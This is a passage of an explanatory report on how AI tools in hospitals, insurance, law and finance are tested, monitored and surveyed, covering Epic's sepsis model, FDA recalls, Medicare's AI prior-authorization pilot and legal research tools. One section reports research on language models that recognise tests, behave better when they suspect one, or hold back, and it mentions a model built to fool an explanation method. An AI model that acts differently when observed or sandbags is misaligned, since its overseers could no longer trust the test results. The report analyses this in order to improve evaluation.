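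Reynolds also warns against combining results from tests of different things. A developer may show that its model answers legal questions well, and a law firm may show that its lawyers catch most errors in a sample of memos. Even if both results are sound, they may not support the claim that the firm's finished work will be reliable, because the first test did not include the firm's product and the second may not have included the same kinds of errors.

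### Detecting a decline

Patients and practices change even if the vendor changes nothing, so a hospital has to keep measuring how well an AI tool performs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment. They propose treating monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests, with a stated false-alarm rate and chance of detecting a meaningful decline in performance.

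Suppose that 20% of a hospital's sepsis alerts are correct, and that staff want to know if the share falls to 15%. That would raise the number of false alerts for each correct one from four to nearly six. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting the decline, the number of alerts they need is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.20\times0.80}+0.842\sqrt{0.15\times0.85}}{0.20-0.15}\right)^{2}\approx 370$$

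The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. The hospital investigates if 61 or fewer of the 370 alerts are correct, compared with the 74 expected at the original 20% rate. At ten alerts a day, the test takes 37 days, provided that staff learn the outcome of every alert. For a group of patients who account for a tenth of the alerts, it takes about a year. The formula also assumes that the original 20% rate is known exactly. If the hospital has to estimate that rate, the test needs about 710 alerts from before the change and about 710 from after.

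Dolin and colleagues point out that an average can hide a decline in one group. If a group receives a tenth of all alerts and its share of correct alerts falls from 20% to 10%, the overall share falls only from 20% to 19%. At ten alerts a day, staff would need about 9,800 alerts, or 2.7 years, to detect the decline in the overall figure. If they looked at the group separately, they would need 83 of its alerts, or 83 days.

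But each separate check adds another chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs an independent 5% test every week has a $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%, chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. If it made each test strict enough to reduce that yearly chance to 5%, each weekly test would have less than a 2% chance of detecting the fall from 20% to 15%, compared with about 26% before.

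A sequential chart uses the data better because it adds up evidence from week to week. The most common kind is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each alert changes a running total according to how much better a rate of 15% explains the result than a rate of 20% does:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+w_t),\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}\ln(0.15/0.20)=-0.29 & \text{if the alert was correct}\\ \ln(0.85/0.80)=+0.06 & \text{if it was false}\end{cases}$$

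While 20% of alerts are correct, the total tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. If only 15% are correct, the total tends to rise, and staff investigate when it passes a limit. By a standard approximation, a limit of 4 produces a false alarm about once every 18 months and detects the decline after about 36 days on average. The weekly tests at the 5% level would detect it about nine days sooner but would raise a false alarm about every five months. A hospital with many charts for different groups and measures also has to control false alarms across all of them. Dolin and colleagues list methods for this.

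An alarm doesn't show what caused it. The share of alerts that are correct can fall just because sepsis has become rarer. If a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, and sepsis falls from 3% of patients to 2.2%, the share of correct alerts falls from 20% to 15%, although the model distinguishes patients as well as before. Nurses still have more false alerts to deal with, but retraining the model may not help.

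Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. Sepsis becomes apparent within days, but a hospital tracking 30-day readmissions has to wait a month for each patient's result, and a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. A bank that needs 370 outcomes can't start counting until the first loans are a year old. Meanwhile, it can monitor inputs that are available immediately, such as applicants' incomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cautions that many changes in the inputs are harmless, and that reacting to all of them wastes money and can lead an institution to switch off a good model.

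### When an alert prevents the event

Outcomes can also mislead when the alert changes them. Suppose 100 patients trigger sepsis alerts, and 20 of them would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent shock in ten of the 20. Those ten alerts are then counted as false. The share of alerts counted as correct falls from 20% to 10% because the alerts worked, and the chart described above would soon raise an alarm.

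*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission. Clinicians who trust the model arrange more follow-up for high-risk patients, so the usual accuracy measures are biased unless analysts adjust for who received the extra follow-up.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that analysts can monitor a model using only patients who received no extra treatment, if they compare patients with the same score. Untreated patients are mostly those the model rated as low-risk, so as a group they give a distorted picture of its overall accuracy. But among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for example, about 30% should have the event. A change in that figure is a valid warning if doctors choose whom to treat using only the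 score and other recorded facts. It is also valid if doctors use unrecorded facts, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

The method works poorly when doctors follow the model too closely. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left almost no untreated high-risk patients to learn from. When the model became worse mainly for high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect the decline. One remedy they mention is to withhold the model's advice for randomly chosen patients where that is ethical, which is easier to justify for nausea than for sepsis.

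Feng and colleagues tested their CUSUM chart on old records from 2,434 surgical patients, using it to monitor a model that predicts nausea after anesthesia. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring in December 2019. The chart started to rise in May 2020 but didn't raise an alarm until late that year. By then there were several possible causes, including a change in anti-nausea treatment and a different mix of patients during the pandemic. The test assumed that outcomes are known immediately, so a real hospital would probably have waited longer for the alarm.

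### Models that recognize a test

Unlike drugs, language models can pick up signs that they are being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. In May 2026 Anthropic looked for it with natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into sentences. It found signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files. In the second test, the model never mentioned any suspicion in its output. Anthropic found signs of awareness in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

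These percentages are rough. The method sometimes invents details, and a sentence about a "constructed scenario" does not prove that suspecting a test changed the model's behavior. Coding problems also differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides being tests. Still, the gap is large, and Anthropic reports that recent Claude models increasingly state such suspicions openly.

Awareness of being tested matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model deletes files, deceives a user or ignores a restriction. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in actual use. Running more tests doesn't fix this, because 30,000 recognized tests without a failure support a claim only about recognized tests. The 16% figure may understate the problem, since models may be most likely to recognize the dramatic scenarios that testers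 build to provoke serious misconduct. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that recognizes a coding problem as a test still has to solve it, though it could try harder than usual or hold back.

A hospital can make its own tests harder to recognize by using real records in their usual format, and it can check a random sample of the letters that doctors actually use. Reynolds argues that monitoring of this kind and testing before release cannot replace each other. Monitoring covers real conditions, but it finds a dangerous dose only after the tool has written it for a real patient.

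Evaluation awareness is much less of a concern for a fixed scoring model. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, for example, gives the same record the same score in a test and on the ward. A dishonest developer could still build a model that treats artificial records differently, as Slack's team did to fool SHAP. That trick would not have worked in Mass General Brigham's silent trial, because the trial used real patients.

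## How deployed systems perform in the field

As Wong and colleagues note, hospitals often start using sepsis tools without a local test such as Mass General Brigham's silent trial. Evidence of how the tools perform comes later and in pieces, from recalls, lawsuits and studies of old records. These sources can reveal large faults, but few provide an error rate.

### The first version of Epic's sepsis model

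Epic released version 1 of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, after developing and validating it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 at their own hospital, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic has since released a better model, so this result is out of date, but it is still the best-documented gap between a vendor's performance figure and a hospital's.

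According to Dai and Pratte (2021), sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalizations. Epic's sepsis model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, including 843 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 cases, about two-thirds of the total. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Other ways of counting give higher numbers. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) cites 15 patients per case if the model alerts only once, when a score first crosses the threshold, and 109 if staff respond to every alert and look for sepsis that will begin within four hours.

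Alerts are most valuable when clinicians have missed a patient's sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic cited these patients in the model's defense, but clinicians would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic also objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup, with a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. But *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan used that threshold, a score of 6, for its real alerts, and that it was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

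Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognize as having sepsis, and when.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

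| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score and then receive an alert for the sepsis they already suspected. Early predictions also rest on less data, which may account for part of the drop in performance.

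An explanation could have exposed this fault. Version 1 was simple enough that a list of the inputs contributing most to a score could be accurate, and a nurse who kept seeing antibiotics on that list might have guessed that the alert was responding to the doctor's treatment. A careful buyer would have suspected the same from Epic's definition of sepsis. Yet hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, even though Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into it.

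Neither kind of information would have shown how large the problem was. A hospital could learn that only by testing the model on its own patients. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, enough to measure an AUC to within about 0.04, so one month of silent scoring would have distinguished an AUC of 0.63 from one of 0.76. The published result came about three years after the release. Monitoring for drift would probably have found nothing, because the model performed poorly from the start.

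### The second version

When Epic rebuilt the model in 2022, it adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition, Becker's Hospital Review reported. This time the AUC Epic reported, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to the 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues measured. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so the new model is not just picking up on clinicians' decisions to test or treat.

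The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. At Michigan, 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 12% in 2021, although it caught 60% of the cases in the test, up from 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

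Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts, but Tuttle and colleagues report a possible drawback. They tested the standard version of the model, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals and found 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which then mutes the true alert that follows. A hospital can check for this in its own stored scores before turning muting on.

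In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using version 1. Those organizations can't assume that Michigan's result applies to them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of why version 1 did better in some places than in others, based on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 reduces deaths.

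### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls give a broader view of FDA-cleared devices, though a recall can mean a software correction as well as a withdrawal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records.

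| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events came within 12 months of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorization |
| Recalls and earlier testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one, 7.2% where this information was missing |

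The 43% is a share of the 182 recall events, so a few devices with many recalls have a large effect on it. Lee and colleagues report that it is about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Most of the events (109) involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical study might find before a product goes on sale.

Both studies suggest that untested devices fail more often, but they draw on largely the same devices and so do not confirm each other independently. The link is also weaker than it looks in the raw percentages. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, so some recalls may have had little to do with AI. After adjusting for such differences, they estimated the one-year risk of recall for a typical device at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4%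 where the information was missing. The intervals around these estimates are wide enough that there may be no difference.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch early. Another possibility is that these companies' devices have more users to notice faults.

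The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, although they came from public FDA records.

### Why error reports undercount failures

Manufacturers must also report certain incidents to the FDA's adverse-event database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* by Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports linked to a set of 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown the four most-reported product types account for only 82%. By either figure, most of the AI devices have few reports or none.

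A lack of reports is poor evidence that deployed systems work well. The duty to report covers deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. Nobody can call this a malfunction, since the model also implied a 20% chance that the patient didn't have the disease. If the model gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but no single case would lead to a report, and only someone who collects all 100 results could see the error.

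Doctors tend to ignore a tool they find useless, and they have no reason to report that. Epic's first sepsis model could have missed two-thirds of cases for years without a single report, because each missed patient looks like an ordinary case of sepsis that developed in a hospital. Recall counts are also incomplete, because Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

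The existing reports are hard to interpret. All 943 omit the location of the event, and 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional. In both reports classified as deaths, the reporter did not attribute the death to the device. In another case, a heart scan missed a patient's disease, but the company traced the mistake to an analyst, not the software. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the number of reports, and a company with many reports may just be more conscientious about filing them.

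Better explanations would do little to reveal the failures that reports miss, because those failures are patterns across many patients. A hospital can find them by comparing predictions with outcomes, often within weeks for a common condition. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on changes in their devices' data and conditions of use.

### Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot

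Some deployed systems are used for payment decisions instead of diagnosis. One example is Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approvals, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) started it in six states on 1 January 2026, and it will run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors send their approval requests to private companies, which use AI to evaluate them.

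The most quoted result comes from Texas, where Cohere Health is the vendor and approvals rose from 62% to 84% after physician review. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* credits these figures to Washington Post Intelligence. Of every 100 requests, the AI approved 62, physicians approved 22 of the other 38, and 16 remained unapproved. Nonalgorithmic concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI did not approve.

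The arithmetic is right (22 of 38 is 58%), but "reversed" implies that the AI had rejected those requests. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* notes that, according to CMS, licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. If so, the AI can only approve a request or pass it on to a clinician. A system that passed on every doubtful request could produce the same gap without making a mistake. Some requests may also have won approval after the doctor supplied a missing document.

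The gap also leaves out any of the 62 AI-approved requests that did not meet Medicare's rules and any of the 16 unapproved requests that deserved approval. The physicians' decisions are not a perfect standard either, because the AI's output may have influenced them. To measure the error rate, CMS would need independent clinicians to review a random sample from all three groups without knowing the earlier decisions.

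The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained about 1,000 pages of the agency's records through its lawsuit, and they contain more about how the program ran than about the accuracy of its AI. Vendors were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours but often did not, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Vendors earn money from denials that survive appeal, and a low quality score reduces their payments by only 5% to 10%. These facts don't prove that any particular denial was wrong, but they give CMS good reason to check.

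High approval rates can also mislead. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, so a high approval rate in Ohio during that period would have been no evidence about the AI.

Earlier disclosure of Innovaccer's warning would have alerted doctors before the first patient had to wait. Monitoring revealed the delays within weeks because CMS required regular status reports. But Nonalgorithmic points out that CMS did not publicly announce its compliance demands to vendors. A test on old requests with known decisions could have measured accuracy before the launch, but Innovaccer complained there was no time for full testing with doctors.

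For individual patients, a stated reason for a denial matters most, because a doctor can then supply what is missing or appeal. A report from Senator Cantwell's office quotes a Washington state health system whose physicians had received denials "with no explanation".

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

An older case shows that a system can fail badly even when its rules are simple. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often with no human involvement. The software did not learn from data, and one of its rules spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. As a result, someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits appeared to have hidden income in the weeks without work. The software sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and it treated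 failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. It reversed 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part, so human involvement helped but still left far too many errors.

Unlike the gap in Texas, these figures are error rates, because reviewers re-examined the cases and decided whether there had been fraud. The figures came much too late to help the people accused, and every other safeguard would have worked sooner. Most claimants would have spotted the mistake at once if the agency had shown them the week-by-week calculation, and an accountant could have found it by reading the rule. If the agency had checked ten findings before sending any letters, it would almost certainly have found several that were wrong.

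### Legal research tools

Lawyers have better measurements of their AI tools than most professions do. In *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked the AI research tools of the two largest legal publishers about 200 questions. LexisNexis, one of the two, had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

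| Tool (2024 versions) | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49% | 43% |

The remaining answers were incomplete. In one error, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the links, which lead to real documents. A lawyer could easily have thought the promise covered more. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask.

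Both figures could be right. The Stanford team deliberately included hard questions, some with false premises, so its percentages do not measure error rates in ordinary use. Thomson Reuters' figure is closer to what a firm wants to know, but outsiders could not check it. Both publishers have since released newer tools. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison in which three smaller legal products and ChatGPT all scored higher than a group of lawyers on research questions. The comparison did not include Lexis or Westlaw, so their current error rates remain unclear.

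AI errors have reached the courts. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, lawyers filed a brief based on an outline made with Westlaw, CoCounsel (another Thomson Reuters product) and Google's Gemini. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and it is unclear which tool invented them. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him before he looked up the cases, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such incidents, which had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. Like the FDA's database, it includes only errors that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs contained no errors.

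A lawyer can catch most of these errors on the day they occur by opening each cited case and reading the relevant passage. A link to the case is more useful than an account of the model's reasoning, because the lawyer can compare the answer with the source. Publishing the model's design would not have revealed that the tool had misdescribed a particular case. A firm can also test a tool before buying it. If the tool hallucinates on 17% of the firm's usual questions, a test of 20 such questions with known answers has a 98% chance of exposing at least one hallucination. A senior lawyer could write and mark the test in a few days.

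## Surveys of what professional users ask for and do

Surveys have asked professionals whether they want evidence from tests of AI tools on their own institution's cases, and have asked institutions whether they collect it. A law firm, for example, can test a research tool on 20 of its own questions, and a hospital can run a sepsis model on a month of records before staff see its alerts. A doctor who calls validation essential may still use a tool that nobody has validated, so the two sets of answers can differ.

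### What physicians ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is based on responses from 1,692 US physicians, collected between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The AMA gives no response rate and included some incomplete questionnaires. Physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to take part.

The AMA asked physicians how important each of 21 attributes was for adopting AI tools in their own practice. On a five-point scale, 88% gave a 4 or 5 to having safety and efficacy "validated by a trusted entity and monitored over time", and 86% did so for assurances of data privacy. High ratings were common, however. 19 of the 21 attributes got a 4 or 5 from a majority of physicians, all except recommendations from leaders (48%) and use by other physicians (44%). The top item also combines validation with monitoring, so physicians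 could not rate the two separately.

A second question is more informative because it made physicians rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Random answers would give each action an average rank of 4.0.

| Regulatory action | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 |
| Surveillance after release, including error reports and audits | 3.4 |
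| More oversight of AI medical devices | 3.6 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 |
| Requirements for insurers that use AI to judge medical necessity | 4.4 |
| Requirements for patient consent | 4.7 |
| Requirements to tell patients about AI use | 4.8 |

Liability came first for 31% of the physicians. Monitoring ranked well ahead of telling patients, but the list did not include explanations, human review of AI decisions or disclosure by vendors. The AMA also did not publish a figure for explanations among the 21 attributes. The survey is therefore good evidence that physicians want validation, monitoring and clear liability, but not that they want these more than explanations.

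Physicians seem to want conventional evidence. When asked to pick the two kinds of evidence they look for, half of the 422 who answered chose peer-reviewed literature and 40% chose US clinical trials. Few FDA-cleared devices had been tested in a trial that measured patient outcomes.

The AMA's leaders ask for more than validation. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the association's chief executive calls for transparency, accountability and physician oversight, and one of its councils reports that concerns about explainability "linger". A European qualitative study, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), reports that clinicians have to check AI tools themselves but lack the time, the training and the information from manufacturers. It recommends standard documents such as model cards. Because the study is qualitative,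 it can't measure how many clinicians have this problem.

Physicians are using AI before they have the evidence they ask for. According to the AMA, the share who use it for at least one task in their practice rose from 48% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. Much of this use is for paperwork and reading. The most common use, summarizing research and standards of care, rose from 13% to 39%. Physicians may feel able to judge a summary without a trial, though an omission is hard to notice without reading the original.

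### How many hospitals test their predictive models

The best data on practice come from an annual American Hospital Association survey funded by the US government. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the survey for the federal health-technology office, ONC, then called ASTP. Replies came from 2,253 acute care hospitals between April and September 2024, a response rate of 51%, and the chief information officer usually answered.

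The survey asked hospitals what share of their predictive models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". They could answer all, most, some, few, none or don't know. The table covers hospitals that use such models.

| Type of evaluation | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
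| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after installation | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The headline figure of 82% for accuracy testing includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, so comparing it with earlier results can overstate the improvement. Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health studied the 2023 answers, and ACDIS's *61% of hospitals using AI-systems do not evaluate models for bias* gives their results as 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Those match the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. On that measure, accuracy testing rose by about eight points rather than 21.

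In 2024, 15% of respondents could not say whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% could not say whether it had tested them for bias. Only 3% to 5% seem to have answered "none". Some of those who didn't know may work at hospitals that ran no such tests, since they were the people most likely to have heard of one.

The average also hides a large gap between hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system and those that are independent.

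| All or most models evaluated | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2023 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| Monitoring after installation | Not asked | 38% | Not asked | 62% |

All of the improvement was in hospitals that belong to systems. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so their small changes could be chance, but they show no sign of catching up. The gap between rural and urban hospitals was smaller (60% and 75% for accuracy in 2024).

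Hospitals that build their own models test more often. Nong's team, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, attributes this to the similar skills that building and testing require. Hospitals without those skills buy models they can't check, even though they most need to know whether the vendor's figures apply to their patients.

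The question's wording probably makes hospital systems look more thorough than they are. A rural hospital can truthfully answer "all models" if its parent system tested them at a university hospital 200 miles away, where a different alert threshold may be right. For-profit hospitals gave nearly the same answer about every type of evaluation (83% for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% for monitoring). One possible explanation is that a few chains answered centrally for all their hospitals. If so, the survey has far fewer independent answers than replies.

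The survey also did not define "evaluated", so Mass General Brigham's silent trial of more than five months and an afternoon spent looking at 50 alerts would both count. No one checked the hospitals' answers. The number of hospitals that reported an evaluation is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many have a test result that could change a decision.

### Generative tools and vendor information

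Hospitals have since adopted generative AI on a large scale. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed the hospital association's next survey, which ran from April to October 2025 and had a 55% response rate. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put generative AI use at 32% in 2024, but counted only tools built into the record software. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, almost double.

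Thirty-four percent of hospitals now use AI to write discharge summaries, and two-thirds of these hospitals get the tool only from the company that supplies their record software. Richwine and colleagues did not report how many hospitals had tested these tools, and the 2024 figures on testing cover only predictive models.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked hospitals whether they had evaluated their generative tools for accuracy, but it gave "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy. A hospital could therefore answer yes after asking its doctors whether they liked the discharge letters a tool wrote, even though a doctor can find a letter useful when it contains the wrong dose.

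The same questionnaire asked hospitals for what share of their AI tools they had information on development, testing and use, and for what share end users could see that information. Hospitals received these questions during the first year of the federal model card. The survey, which ONC had long helped to run, had already collected answers on this closely related point when ONC complained that it knew of no public evidence of anyone opening a card. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept the question about hospitals' information in this year's questionnaire but dropped the one about end users.

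Even complete answers would not settle the argument over model cards, because people can have information without using it. A hospital could measure use by recording who opens each card and whether a committee then rejects a tool, changes a threshold or orders a local test. Showing that the cards improve decisions would require a comparison, for example between committees that receive the vendor's test results and committees that receive only a sales presentation. Experiments have shown that clinicians can value an explanation that does not improve their accuracy, and the same could be true of a model card.

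One commercial survey suggests that hospitals lack vendor documents they need to audit their AI. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that 41% of hospital leaders surveyed by Black Book named the limited availability of documents such as model cards and drift reports as a barrier to auditing. Only 29% had implemented AI policies. Black Book sells research on health technology, so its survey deserves less weight here than a federal survey with published methods.

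### How well banks understand their models

British regulators have asked financial firms how well they understand the AI they use, a question missing from the hospital surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms used AI. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Of the firms using AI, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of it and 34% a complete one. The regulators attributed the partial understanding mainly to models bought from other companies, which firms understood less well than their own.

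Third parties supplied a third of financial services firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Foundation models accounted for 17% of uses.

These answers are hard to interpret because each firm decided for itself what understanding means. A small lender with one short scorecard can truthfully claim to understand its AI completely, but a bank that uses a foundation model can't, because even the model's developer doesn't fully understand it. From such a bank, "partial" is the more reassuring answer. The survey also counts firms, not loans or customers, and a compliance manager's answer is weak evidence of what a loan officer knows when using a score.

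The two regulators opened a new edition of their survey in 2026, which also covers AI agents. According to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a notice from the law firm Burges Salmon, the survey is voluntary and results are expected by the end of the year. If firms have kept buying models at the same rate, the share that only partly understand the models they use may well have risen. That would not necessarily make their lending worse, provided they test the models they buy.

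### How requests become requirements

Physicians' wish for validation has little effect on a vendor until someone with purchasing power makes it a condition of purchase. In the AMA's survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted about adopting AI or to be responsible for it. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 66% made a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. A quarter of the hospitals named four groups or officials as accountable. Sharing responsibility can bring in more expertise, but each group may assume that another has done the evaluation.

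Such a committee can write its demands into a contract, and increasingly has outside guidance to copy. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025), the main US hospital accreditor, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI that aimed to spread good practice to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organizations. Their first guidance, issued on 17 September, recommends AI policies, local validation and monitoring, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding.

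In 2026 the coalition published detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a certification for the responsible use of AI, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists five areas that it covers:

- governance
- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring and validation of safety and performance
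- transparency, education and training

The certification shows that a hospital has a process for testing AI products such as its sepsis alert. It does not evaluate the individual products, so the alert may still perform badly.

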